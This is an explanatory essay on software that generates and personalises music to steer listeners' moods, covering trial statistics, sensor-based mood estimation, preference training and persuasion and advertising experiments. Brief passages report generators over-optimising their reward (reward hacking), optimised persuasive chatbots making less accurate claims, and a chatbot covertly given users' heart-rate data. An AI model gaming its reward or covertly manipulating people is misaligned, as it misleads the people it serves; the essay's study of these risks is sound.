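Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. A university could recruit 800 volunteers to look for an effect of 0.2, but the 12,800 needed for an effect of 0.05 would strain most research budgets, and few outsiders could recruit the 80,000 needed for an effect as small as Facebook's. If the auditor also measures mood beforehand, and those scores correlate with the later ones at 0.7, only about half as many people are needed. Dropouts raise the number, and so does assigning whole shops or days to one kind of music, as in the wine study.

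The same arithmetic shows why listeners can't realistically check for themselves whether a playlist relaxes them. Suppose a listener's calm varies as much from one session to the next as it does between people. To detect an effect of 0.2, they would need 400 sessions with the tuned music and 400 without, or more than two years at one session a day. If their calm varied only half as much, the same effect would be 0.4 relative to that variation, and about 200 days would be enough. They would also need the music to be chosen at random each day, without knowing which version they were hearing, because the tape study shows how far a label can mislead people.

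In an afternoon, a platform with a million listeners in each test group can detect an effect of 0.004 standard deviations. On the earlier scale of calm from 0 to 100, where the standard deviation is 20, that is less than a tenth of a point. No listener could feel such a change, but the platform can measure it, keep whatever caused it and test something else the next day.

Small effects can also be worth money. Suppose daily listening time has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and a change to the music raises it by d = 0.02. That is an average of 36 extra seconds per person, or a million extra hours a day across 100 million listeners.

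An auditor working without the platform's help can use automated test accounts to record what a service plays, but needs real volunteers to measure its effect on mood. Even with many volunteers, the auditor could miss that effect, because a personalised service may be trying to calm some people and energise others. If it succeeds equally well with both, the average change in arousal is zero, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the music does nothing. To avoid this, the auditor needs the platform's record of which effect it intended for each person.

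## How does a system compose for one listener and adjust to their response?

Muzak planned its programmes around the average worker's tiredness. Software can instead tailor music to one listener through a closed loop. It measures the listener, estimates how they feel, picks musical settings, generates the sound, then measures again and adjusts.

A closed-loop system can be as simple as a thermostat. An app that slows its music whenever the listener's pulse rises follows a fixed rule, and will keep following it even if the music never calms anyone. An optimising generator also gives the listener's response a numerical score, and changes what it plays to raise that score.

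### The decision rule

At each step, the system picks the music x that has the highest expected reward R, given the listener's state s:

x* = argmax E[R | s, x]

The state is whatever the system has recorded about the listener, such as their pulse, the time of day and the mood they reported. The reward is a number the company has chosen to raise. The system estimates the expected reward from earlier sessions in which people in a similar state heard similar music.

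Suppose an anxious listener has been playing fast music and rates their calm at 20 out of 100. An app can play them ten minutes of fast, medium or slow music, and has these (invented) estimates of what would follow:

| Next ten minutes | Calm afterwards | Further minutes listened | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (120 beats per minute) | 24 | 25 | 30p |
| Medium (90) | 40 | 40 | 20p |
| Slow (60) | 32 | 15 | 10p |

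If the reward is reported calm, the app plays medium music. Slow music does worse here, perhaps because the sudden change annoys people. Ten minutes later the listener's calm is 40, and the app now estimates that slow music would raise it to 60 and medium music only to 46, so it switches to slow music. The app has moved the listener from fast to slow music in two steps without anyone writing a rule for that sequence.

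If the company changes the reward to minutes listened, the app still starts with medium music. But relaxed people may fall asleep or put down their phones, so at a calm of 40, medium music might keep them listening for another 35 minutes and slow music for only 15. The app stays with medium music, and the listener's calm reaches 46 instead of 60. If the reward is purchases, the app plays fast music from the start, because 3% of anxious listeners then buy something for £10. The listener's calm reaches only 24.

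The company's two versions of the app differ only in the score they maximise, which is calm in one and listening time in the other. Nobody could tell them apart for the first ten minutes, because both play the same music.

The app can't learn about music it never plays, so it must sometimes try something other than its best guess. If it aims for calm but plays one of the other two options one time in ten, average calm after the first ten minutes falls from 40 to 38.8. The average drop is small, but one listener in 20 hears fast music and ends up 16 points less calm than they could have been.

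Learning from one person is also slow. By the earlier calculation, the 8-point gap between medium and slow music would take about 200 daily sessions to detect, so the app has to base most of its estimates on data from other people.

### Estimating how someone feels

The simplest way to find out how a listener feels is to ask, but few people want to answer a question every few minutes. Sensors can run all day, though mood is hard to infer from their readings.

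For *The BEATS Dataset*, Gutierrez Serafin, Guha and Kawsar (2026) recorded the pulse, sweat, skin temperature and movement of 30 people who wore a wristband for 21 days. They collected more than 10,000 hours of data, but only 262 of those hours, about 25 minutes per person per day, overlapped with the study's music. Movement distorts such signals, and people sweat from heat as well as from emotion. Gutierrez Serafin and colleagues say it is still unclear how tempo, pitch and timbre affect the bodily responses associated with music's benefits.

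Heart rate is also a poor guide to whether a feeling is pleasant, since fear, delight and exercise can all raise it. Some researchers have therefore turned to electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the head. One theory links pleasant feelings to greater activity at the front left of the brain than at the front right.

*A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (Monroy-D'Croz, Ramirez-Melendez and Cespedes-Guevara, 2026) tested this theory with sensors at two places on the forehead. The researchers asked 22 people to make themselves feel happy or sad in 16 trials of 30 seconds, while software turned their brain signals into music. The signal did not reliably differ between happy and sad trials, and the instruction explained only 0.40% of its variation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the signal differed by 0.023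 between happy and sad trials and by 0.072 between people with and without musical training. A product built on this signal might therefore respond more to a listener's musical training than to their mood.

Nobody asked the participants how they felt during the trials, so they may still have changed their moods. They also had only 14 seconds of silence to recover from each mood before the next instruction. The software may have hidden some of the effect too, because it rescaled each reading against the previous 20 seconds. Someone who stayed happy throughout could have scored much the same as someone who stayed sad.

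More electrodes and more elaborate software seem to help. *MindMelody* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 32 people watching music videos, and tested its software on people whose data it had not been trained on. The software identified valence correctly 76.8% of the time and arousal 72.4% of the time. If these were choices between high and low, and the errors were independent, it would place a listener in the correct quarter of the valence-arousal grid about 56% of the time. Emotions are also probably easier to detect in people watching emotional videos in a laboratory than in people answering emails on a train.

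### Turning a mood into music

The system then turns its estimate into musical settings. Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues set the gap between successive eighth notes to 0.3 − 0.15A seconds, where A is the listener's estimated arousal from 0 to 1. The tempo was therefore 100 beats per minute at the lowest arousal, 133 in the middle and 200 at the highest. They used estimated valence to select one of seven scales, ordered from the brightest-sounding to the darkest.

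These formulas match the music to the listener's current state. An anxious person with an arousal of 0.9 would hear music at about 182 beats per minute, which might keep them anxious. To calm someone, a system also needs a target state that differs from their current one.

*BREATH* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi that measures a listener's heart and breathing rates by radar, without physical contact. A language model uses these readings, along with details such as the time and room temperature, to choose a tempo, style, instruments and one of five traditional Chinese scales. A second model then generates the audio. In one example, a pulse of 87 at 11:10 pm led to calming music for sleep. In another, faster breathing led to faster, more percussive music. Signs of higher arousal can therefore lead to opposite kinds of music, depending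 on the system's goal.

The main test of BREATH was whether the generator used the intended scale. It did so 87% of the time when it received the scale as a separate input, 43% when the written prompt named the scale, and 22% with an ordinary prompt, which is close to the 20% expected by chance. A composer, two music technology researchers and several other people tried the system and gave favourable feedback, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether it changed anyone's mood.

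Agres, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether people hear the emotion that their generator, *AffectMachine-Pop*, is set to convey. It takes two numbers, valence and arousal, and composes in the style of 1960s and 1970s pop using rules that musicians tuned by hand. Valence mainly determines the chords, while arousal controls tempo, loudness and how busy the drums are. The researchers played 39 clips of about half a minute to 24 people. The settings explained 93% of the variation in average valence ratings and 86% in average arousal ratings.

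These figures make the control look more precise than it would be for one listener. The ratings were averaged across people and clips, apparently down to about five points on each scale, which hides most individual disagreement. Listeners also rated the emotion they heard in the music, not what they felt. They rated clips meant to sound pleasant but calm as only moderately pleasant, and the same combination caused problems in the earlier test of AI-generated clips.

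### Generating without a pause

A generator that takes a minute to produce a song can't respond to a listener's mood halfway through the song. *Live Music Models* (2025) describes two Google DeepMind systems that generate a continuous stream of music instead. One of them, Magenta RealTime, composes two seconds at a time, using the previous ten seconds of audio and a description of the desired style. On a powerful chip, it generates audio at 1.8 times playback speed.

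Magenta RealTime can also blend two descriptions and gradually shift the balance between them. The researchers tested 128 such transitions, each in six steps over a minute. According to software that compared the audio with the descriptions, the music moved smoothly towards the new style but kept traces of the old one. This could suit an app designed to calm people without abrupt changes in the music.

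The other system, Lyria RealTime, runs on Google's servers. *DEMON* (2026) lists tempo, brightness, density and key among Lyria's controls, and says changes take at least two seconds to take effect. But *MazzikaAI* (2026), which uses Lyria RealTime to accompany Arabic music, reports that the tempo can't change while a stream is open, so the software has to reconnect to change it. This limits mood apps because tempo is among the best-supported ways to change arousal.

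### Measuring the response

MindMelody comes closest to a complete loop. Its EEG software estimates the listener's valence and arousal. A language model then uses a set of about 1,000 entries from music-therapy guidelines and research to plan the tempo, instruments and loudness. A generator turns the plan into ten seconds of music, and the software measures the listener's brain activity again.

If the new reading is e′ and the goal is e*, the next target is e′ + α(e* − e′), where α is the fraction of the remaining gap to close in one step. Suppose the goal is an arousal of 0.3, the reading is 0.8 and α is 0.4. The next target is 0.8 + 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.6. If the listener reaches only 0.7, the target after that is 0.54.

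A biased sensor can stop this from working. Suppose the listener's true arousal is 0.6, but the sensor reads 0.2 too high. The system sees 0.8 and sets a target of 0.6, so it plays music suited to the state the listener is already in. Even if the music always had exactly the intended effect, the listener would stay at 0.6 and never reach 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues compared MindMelody with a playlist chosen by a person and with two simpler versions of their generator. Every participant tried all four, in random order and without being told which was which. Estimated valence rose by 0.22 with MindMelody and 0.18 with the playlist. Participants also rated MindMelody slightly more helpful (4.18 versus 4.01 out of 5), although they thought the playlist sounded more natural.

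The paper does not give the number of participants. Given how much the results varied, a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance with ten people but would be hard to dismiss with 100. The rise in valence is also an estimate from the EEG software that helped to choose the music. If some sounds alter the brain signal without improving mood, the system would still count them as successes.

The comparison also can't isolate the benefit of adjusting to the listener, because the full system differed from the simpler versions in other ways. Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues suggest a better design, called a yoked control, in which some participants hear music generated from another person's brain signals. Both people hear the same music, but it responds to only one of them, so any consistent advantage for that person must come from the music responding to them.

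### Training generators on people's preferences

A company can also train a generator to increase a reward before any particular listener uses it. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) made the first large-scale attempt with music in *MusicRL*, using Google's MusicLM generator. Users typed a description, heard two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the one they preferred, which gave the researchers 300,000 comparisons.

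The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each clip. They modelled the probability that people prefer clip A to clip B as 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give clip A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance. They then adjusted MusicLM to produce clips with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

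The reward model correctly predicted only 60% of choices it had not seen. The researchers did no better when they judged 156 of the pairs themselves, which suggests that individual tastes differ a lot or that many pairs were nearly equal. But even a weak signal can add up over 300,000 comparisons, and experienced listeners preferred the retrained generator to the original 74% of the time, excluding ties. A version that also used automatic scores for sound quality and fit to the description won 87% of the time.

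People apparently did not pick winners by how well the clips followed instructions. The clip that software rated as the better match for the description won only 51.6% of the time, and the one with better sound quality won 53.3%. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) similarly finds that musicality matters more to users than fit to the description. Someone who asks for relaxing music may therefore choose the catchier clip, which would fit the earlier result for Suno's calm piece.

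A generator trained too far on a reward can also learn to raise its score in ways that don't improve the music, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. When Cideron and colleagues trained their generator on sound quality alone, the predicted user preference eventually began to fall.

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) explains that DPO trains on pairs of clips, making the generator more likely than the original model to produce the preferred clip in each pair and less likely to produce the other. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO with only about 2,000 pairs, which experts picked by ranking four clips at a time. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes three reward models, for musicality,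 accurate lyrics and fit to the prompt.

Developers also increasingly replace human judges with software. *VIBE* (2026) surveys several such systems, including one that derives its reward from the generator's internal consistency. Software judges are cheap, but *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) notes that researchers have documented several biases in audio models used as judges. Another approach makes the score an input, so a user can request music with a high predicted preference score. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), the correlation between requested and achieved scores was 0.44 to 0.52, so the control is useful but far from exact.

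All of these methods learn what people like on average. Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences*, tried to learn one listener's taste from rankings alone. They used 16 simulated listeners, each with a hidden rule such as "all notes should be low". Over 20 rounds, a language model wrote three pieces, received a ranking of them, and tried again. This closed an average of 52% of the gap between the starting piece's score and a perfect score. Writing 60 varied pieces and picking the best closed 62%. The comparison is a little unfair because someone must also judge all 60 pieces to pick the best. Real listeners are also less consistent than simulated ones.

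It may be easier to learn how much weight a person gives to each of a few existing scoring methods. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for images, fitting personal weights for five scores from a limited number of choices between two images. The weighted combination represented people's preferences better than any single score.

### A recommender that optimises mood

LUCID, which supplied the music for two of the anxiety trials described earlier, has deployed a system with an explicit reward for mood. It recommends existing songs instead of composing new ones, but the decision rule is the same. In Chan, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Music Recommendation*, the reward for each song is

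R = λ₁ × rating + λ₂ × engagement + λ₃ × valence + λ₄ × arousal

Engagement is the share of the song that the person plays. Each weight can range from −1 to 1, and Chan and colleagues say the weights depend on the "product or clinical objective". A sleep app could give arousal a negative weight. If a company set the weight on engagement to 1 and the others to 0, the same system would be tuned only to keep people listening.

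LUCID's users include people with dementia, who may be unable to skip a song or say that it distresses them. Chan and colleagues therefore considered it unethical to try out untested recommendations on them. They trained a simulator on logs from 939 users and 57,822 song plays, then used it to train and test the recommender. They gave valence and arousal weights of 0.5 each, so this version tries to make people feel pleasant and energetic, not calm. These are the simulator's predictions:

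| How it picks songs | Valence | Arousal | Share of each song played | Share of catalogue used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.20 | 0.17 | 64% | 28.7% |
| Copying LUCID's earlier system | 0.48 | 0.43 | 77% | 2.9% |
| Trained on the mood reward | 0.50 | 0.45 | 73% | 2.2% |
| Always the highest prediction | 0.61 | 0.55 | 57% | 0.2% |

Training on mood raised predicted valence and arousal by about 4% compared with the copy of the earlier system, but lowered engagement by about 5%. As in the worked example, there was a slight trade-off between better moods and longer listening. Always choosing the song with the highest prediction gave the best predicted moods, but used only about 14 of the catalogue's 6,988 songs.

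Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect flaws in the simulator, because they used it both to train the recommender and to judge it. The simulator explained about 43% of the variation in users' valence after a session. Removing the recommended song from its inputs lowered that figure only to 40%, while removing the user's history lowered it to 4%. The simulator therefore predicts fairly well who will feel good after a session, but says little about which songs make them feel that way. One song may have little effect on a whole session, but a recommender that optimises mood has to estimate that effect.

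### What is on sale, and what is only patented

In late 2026, developers can use Lyria RealTime through Google's programming interface or run Magenta RealTime themselves. Adding a sensor is then fairly easy. *Encypher* (2026), for example, describes a system in which dancers' movements continuously steer Lyria RealTime. These generators supply only the music, so developers have to add the estimate of mood and the reward.

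MindMelody, BREATH and the two-electrode system are research prototypes. Consumer apps offer simpler versions. Endel responds to heart rate, and LUCID asks people how they feel before and after a session. Brain.fm does not measure its listeners' brain rhythms.

Streaming services group music by mood and activity, and could guess a listener's mood from what they play and when. But Chan and colleagues know of no large functional music service, including Spotify's playlists, that collects people's reports of their feelings on a comparable scale. Data on behaviour is much easier to collect. *MuChator* (2026) describes a conversational recommender for Douyin Music, a Chinese streaming app. The recommender's reward includes a model trained on what users do. Like Facebook's news feed, such a system could shift people's moods as a side effect.

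MIDiA Research's *Up close and personal* (2023) predicted a service that would give every listener a slightly different version of each song, perhaps matched to their heart rate. Today's generators make such a service more feasible.

Patents need the same caution, because a company can patent an idea without ever using it. In January 2021 Spotify received a US patent on using recordings of a user's voice and surroundings to choose what to play. The software would infer the speaker's emotional state, gender, age or accent from their voice, and use background noise to judge whether they were alone or with others. After the campaign group Access Now objected, Spotify replied that it had never used the technology in its products and had no plans to do so. That assurance is now five years old and did not cover guessing people's mood from what they play.

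## How much stronger could personalisation and optimisation make the effect?

No experiment has isolated how much more strongly generated music affects a listener when software optimises it for them. Small studies have tested parts of the idea, and much larger trials have applied similar methods to advertisements and political arguments. Their results, combined with simple arithmetic, suggest that optimisation might double a small effect on mood. Most of the gain would probably come from learning what works on people in general, and less from personalisation.

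### The closest tests in music

*Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (Jin, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of music that software had generated, chosen or altered for listeners. Only three used a generator trained on music, and only eight had a comparison that could separate the software's effect from that of hearing any music. All eight favoured the software, but publication bias may partly explain this. The median study had 22 participants, none of the studies measured what participants expected, and no other team has repeated any of the findings.

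Jin considers only one of these studies an adequate test of personalisation. It divided 70 people into three groups, who heard music made from their own brain activity, their favourite music, or silence while the experimenters tried to make them anxious. Only the first group showed a significant reduction in the rise in anxiety. But a significant change in one group and not in the others doesn't show that the groups differed, especially when the first had 30 people and the others had 20 each. Nobody heard music made from another person's brain activity, so that might have worked too.

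*Applying Meta-Learning and Iso Principle for Development of EEG-Based Emotion Induction System* (Miyamoto, Tanaka and Nakamura, 2022) came closest to testing a complete loop. Ten people wore EEG headsets and heard 20-second pieces meant to move them to various points on the valence-arousal grid. In one version, the generator's settings stayed fixed at the target. In the other two, software estimated the listener's emotion every four bars and adjusted the settings. One aimed for the target from the start and corrected for half the remaining gap. If the target valence was 0.8 and the estimate was 0.6, it raised the setting by 0.1. The other followed the iso principle, moving gradually from the listener's current mood to the target.

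Both scales ran from 0 to 1. Listeners ended an average of 0.375 from the target with fixed settings, 0.337 with direct correction and 0.331 with the gradual version, so feedback reduced the average distance by about a tenth. Three of the ten listeners ended further from the target with the gradual version than with fixed settings.

Even this small gain may be partly a product of how it was measured. As with MindMelody, the software that steered the music also measured the result. The software Miyamoto and colleagues used also factored the generator's settings into its estimate of the listener's valence, so raising the valence setting would tend to raise the estimate even if the listener felt no different.

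Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Context-AI Tunes*, relied instead on what listeners reported. Their 26 participants did stressful timed sums, then spent four minutes listening either to popular relaxing tracks from YouTube or to music that Suno generated for them. For the generated music, participants rated their stress on a slider and picked keywords that software suggested from a picture of their surroundings. In a busy student centre, average stress fell from about 6 to 2 with the generated music, but only to about 3.2 with the YouTube tracks.

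Participants knew which music the system had made for them, and nobody heard music generated for someone else. One said the music felt as if it was "evolving with me", although the system did not adjust a track once it had started. The benefit may therefore have come from helping to make the music, or from believing it was personal.

*A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) tested software that chose existing songs to give people chills, the shivers or goosebumps that can accompany intense musical pleasure. The software learned each person's taste from six songs and chose from 7,225 Japanese chart entries. One version also used feedback from brain activity, measured in the ear, to update its choices. The 20 people in the analysis had an average of 10.5 chills with updating and 9.5 without, a difference that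 could easily be due to chance. The clearest results came from an easier comparison, between the updated playlist and playlists designed to give little pleasure.

### Picking the best of ten tracks

A simple model shows what a service could gain in principle. Suppose it can play one person any of k tracks, and each track has a true effect on that person's calm, measured in standard deviations, as with d. Across the tracks, these effects have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ.

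If the service knew the effect of every track, it would play the best one. That track's expected effect is μ + τm, where m is the expected maximum of k random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten tracks, m is about 1.54.

In practice the service has only noisy estimates, so the track with the highest estimate may not be the best. Its expected true effect is

μ + ρτm

where ρ is the correlation between estimated and true effects. If the service measures each track n times, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of σ, then

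ρ = τ / √(τ² + σ²/n)

Suppose μ and τ are both 0.1, and σ is 1. About one track in six would then make the listener slightly less calm. A track picked at random has an expected effect of 0.1, and these are the results of picking the apparent best of ten:

| Measurements per track | ρ | True effect of chosen track | Effect it appears to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.65 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
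| 400 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At one session a day, measuring each track 25 times would take about eight months, and measuring each 400 times would take 11 years. Even if each person's best track were known with certainty, a random person hearing their best track would be calmer than a random person hearing nothing only about 57% of the time, compared with 53% for an average track.

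The last column shows how companies' own figures could overstate the effect. The track with the highest score has usually also had some lucky sessions. After 25 measurements per track, a company that reported the top track's score would claim an effect of 0.44, when the true effect was 0.17. To get an unbiased figure, it would have to test that track again on new data.

τ matters most here, but nobody has measured it well for generated music. If τ were 0.3 instead of 0.1, 25 measurements per track would be enough to reach an effect of 0.48. If it were 0.02, even perfect knowledge would give an effect of only 0.13, which is little better than playing tracks at random.

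### Using other listeners' data

A platform can learn partly from other listeners, because some tracks calm almost everyone while others suit only certain people. Suppose half of the variance in effects (τ²) is shared by all listeners and half is personal. With millions of listeners, the platform can measure the shared half almost perfectly. If it uses only that half to pick the best of ten tracks, the effect on a listener it knows nothing about is 0.1 + 1.54 × 0.071, or about 0.21.

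The pooled data alone would give an effect of 0.209, compared with 0.17 from eight months of one person's data. Adding those eight months to the pooled data would raise the effect only to 0.215, because 25 noisy sessions provide little information about the personal half. Perfect knowledge of the listener would add at most another 0.04.

Personalisation matters more if tastes differ more. If only a tenth of the variance were shared, pooled data would give 0.15, and knowing the person would add more. The platform could get some of that gain by grouping listeners who respond alike, without needing years of data from each.

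### Generating new tracks

A generator can also increase the number of tracks to choose from. If a service knew every track's effect exactly, the best of 100 would have an effect of 0.35 and the best of 1,000 an effect of 0.42. But it has no data on a new track. If it has 250 sessions for testing, trying 50 tracks five times each gives an expected effect of 0.15, less than trying ten tracks 25 times each. An endless supply of music is therefore of little use unless the service can score tracks without much testing.

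A more promising approach is to make variations on a track that already works. Suppose a track has an effect of 0.25, and ten variations on it have the same average effect, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best would have an effect of about 0.33, and the service could make the next round of variations from it. A fixed catalogue can't improve this way. The gains would shrink as good variations became harder to find, and each round would need new measurements.

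The model also assumes that each track's effect is constant, but a track that calms someone at bedtime may irritate them at lunchtime. Choosing the right moment for each track could increase the gains, but the service would then have less data on each situation.

The model also assumes that the score is noisy but measures the right thing. If a company optimises something else, more data can't fix the mismatch. Suppose it ranks tracks perfectly by listening time, which correlates at 0.5 with their effect on calm. The expected effect of its chosen track then stays at 0.18, even with data from a billion listeners.

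### Messages written for one person

Personalised text has had much larger tests than personalised music, with mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles influenced them more than non-personalised messages. But Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to people's demographic details. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they warned against concluding from this that personalisation can't work, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

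*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studied debates in which 900 people argued with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had personal information about them. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with this information than without it (p = 0.04), but an author correction in September 2026 changed the p-value to 0.07. The estimated advantage is still large, at 48.7% higher odds of greater agreement. However, its 95% range runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the study can't show whether the personal information helped a lot or not at all.

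Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A music service that misjudges someone's mood might likewise do worse than one that doesn't personalise its music.

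The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compares personalisation directly with optimisation. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, chatbots argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. To personalise the arguments, the researchers gave some chatbots the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. Personalisation shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% range 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the 8.34-point shift from a chatbot with only a basic instruction to be persuasive.

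To optimise the arguments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. With open models, this added 2.32 points, more than five times the gain from personalisation. With commercial models it added only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their drafts were more alike. In the music model, more similar drafts would correspond to a smaller τ, which leaves little to gain from choosing between them.

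Instructing the chatbots to use facts and evidence made them 2.29 points more persuasive, almost as much as choosing from 12 drafts did with the open models. Similarly, a composer who knows that slow, quiet music is calming may already have achieved much of the gain that an optimiser would find. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also had the unintended effect of making their claims less accurate.

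Responding to people may matter more than knowing facts about them. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so some of the difference may come from the extra time spent arguing.

### A chatbot that reads the body

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot persuades people better when it has data on their bodies, as a music app with a pulse sensor would. In a virtual-reality headset, the chatbot argued against opinions held by 24 people, and in some conversations it secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole study, people moved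 towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

These differences are large, but the data may not have caused them. Along with the data, the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It had no such instructions without the data. It also asked questions less often with the data (in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without), so it may have seemed more persuasive because it was more assertive. Giving the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate (a yoked control) would have tested whether the readings mattered.

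### Advertising text trained on clicks

Advertising offers the best evidence of what optimisation can do in a working business. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to write ad text that gets more clicks. The method was much like the one Google's researchers used for MusicLM, except that the reward model learned from clicks on old advertisements that had the same picture and audience but different words.

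In a test from February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or an older one that imitated good advertisements. Advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The 95% range for the relative increase runs from less than 1% to about 13%.

Some of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from. Advertisers with the new model created an average of 19.9 versions of their advertisements, compared with 16.8 for the others, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. In the music model's terms, k went up as well as μ. The new model was trained on total clicks, so it learned what works on average and did not personalise the wording.

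*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test that looks far more impressive. Meta tested ten advertisements written by people alongside 40 AI variations on human originals, and gradually showed the more successful ones to more people. The best AI version got 45.1% more engagement than the best human one, and the top six were all AI versions.

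This doesn't show that AI versions were better on average. If all 50 versions had come from the same bell curve, the best of the 40 AI versions would still be expected to beat the best of the other ten by about 0.6 standard deviations, and AI versions would take all of the top six places about a quarter of the time. Two other experiments found leads of 46.7% and 36.2%, but testing more AI versions than others could produce a lead every time. The distinction matters little to the company, which benefits from being able to test 40 more versions cheaply.

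The prediction model was poor at identifying the best advertisements. The version it ranked first came 43rd out of 50. Its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human one, but a random 30 would include at least five of them about 22% of the time. This comparison slightly understates the model's ability, because the model had already helped to choose which AI versions entered the test. Still, Meta needed real users to find the best advertisement, and a music company would probably need real listeners too.

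Some developers are now trying to optimise for narrower audiences. *One Size, Many Fits* (2026) says that earlier systems for generating advertising images maximised clicks across all users, and proposes training on the preferences of separate groups instead. This is a sensible compromise, because groups capture some differences in taste and provide far more data than one person.

### Why music may gain less

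Clicks are unusually easy to optimise because an advertiser can see within seconds whether thousands of people clicked. Calm is harder to measure, and the sensors that might replace questionnaires are often inaccurate. The EEG software in MindMelody would place a listener in the correct quarter of the valence-arousal grid about 56% of the time. If music matched to the right quarter added 0.1 to the effect and music matched to the wrong one subtracted 0.1, the average gain would be 0.56 × 0.1 − 0.44 × 0.1, or only 0.012.

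Personalisation should work better when the sensor directly measures what the system is trying to change. Jin's review includes a Belgian music player that detects runners' and walkers' footsteps and shifts the beat to match them. People kept in step with the music much more than with a random playlist. Matching the tempo without lining up the beats with the footsteps helped much less. An app that sets a running pace may therefore benefit more from feedback than one that tries to relieve anxiety.

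Effects may also fade as people get used to the music. In the Japanese experiment on chills, the pleasure that software inferred from brain activity fell over a seven-song playlist. Generated music never has to repeat, which might reduce boredom, but it lacks the memories attached to a favourite song. Kondoh and colleagues found that people averaged 20.7 chills from three songs they had chosen because the songs had given them chills before, compared with 6.7 from three songs chosen by someone else. The best personalised playlist produced only 10.5 from six songs. A service meant to arouse strong feelings might do better to find songs the listener already loves than to generate new ones.

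Music that stirs strong feelings does not necessarily calm people, though. *Comparing the effects of self-selected MUsic versus predetermined music on patient ANXiety* reports a randomised trial with women awaiting gynaecological surgery. Anxiety scores fell by an average of about 5.5 points among the 84 patients who chose their own playlists, and by 7.2 points among those who heard preset music. For relaxation, personalisation may add little to a well-chosen standard programme.

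Finally, skipping lowers a track's average effect. If a track has an effect of 0.25 on those who stay, but 40% of people skip it at once and get no benefit, the average is 0.15. In LUCID's simulation, the system that always chose the song with the best predicted mood also had the lowest share of each song played. Skipping can also distort the optimiser's estimates, because a track that soothes half its audience and drives away the rest will score well if only those who stay rate it.

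## When would personalised mood-tuning become covert manipulation?

Software that optimises music raises whatever measure its owner chooses, and the owner is often not the listener. Suppose four people hear the same slow track. An app plays it to an anxious listener who asked to be calmed down. A shop plays it to keep a customer there longer, because it has found that people who linger spend more. A warehouse plays it to a packer because it reduces mistakes. A streaming service plays it to a subscriber because it predicts that the track will stop them closing the app.

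The track may affect all four people in the same way, so we can't tell from the sound alone whether anyone is manipulating them. Only the anxious listener chose the effect it was meant to have. Philosophers disagree about whether the other three have grounds for complaint, and whether telling them the track's purpose would remove those grounds.

### Hidden influence, or indifference to reasons

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influence on someone's decisions that is hidden from them, unlike persuasion and coercion. Persuasion gives a person something to weigh, and coercion leaves them with only one acceptable option, but in both cases they know they are being influenced.

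Suppose you love martinis but have decided to drink less. If your friends parade martinis in front of you, they are tempting you, not manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing. If they secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, and you stay sober as a result, they have manipulated you, even though you agree that you shouldn't drink. On this account, manipulation doesn't have to lead to a worse decision.

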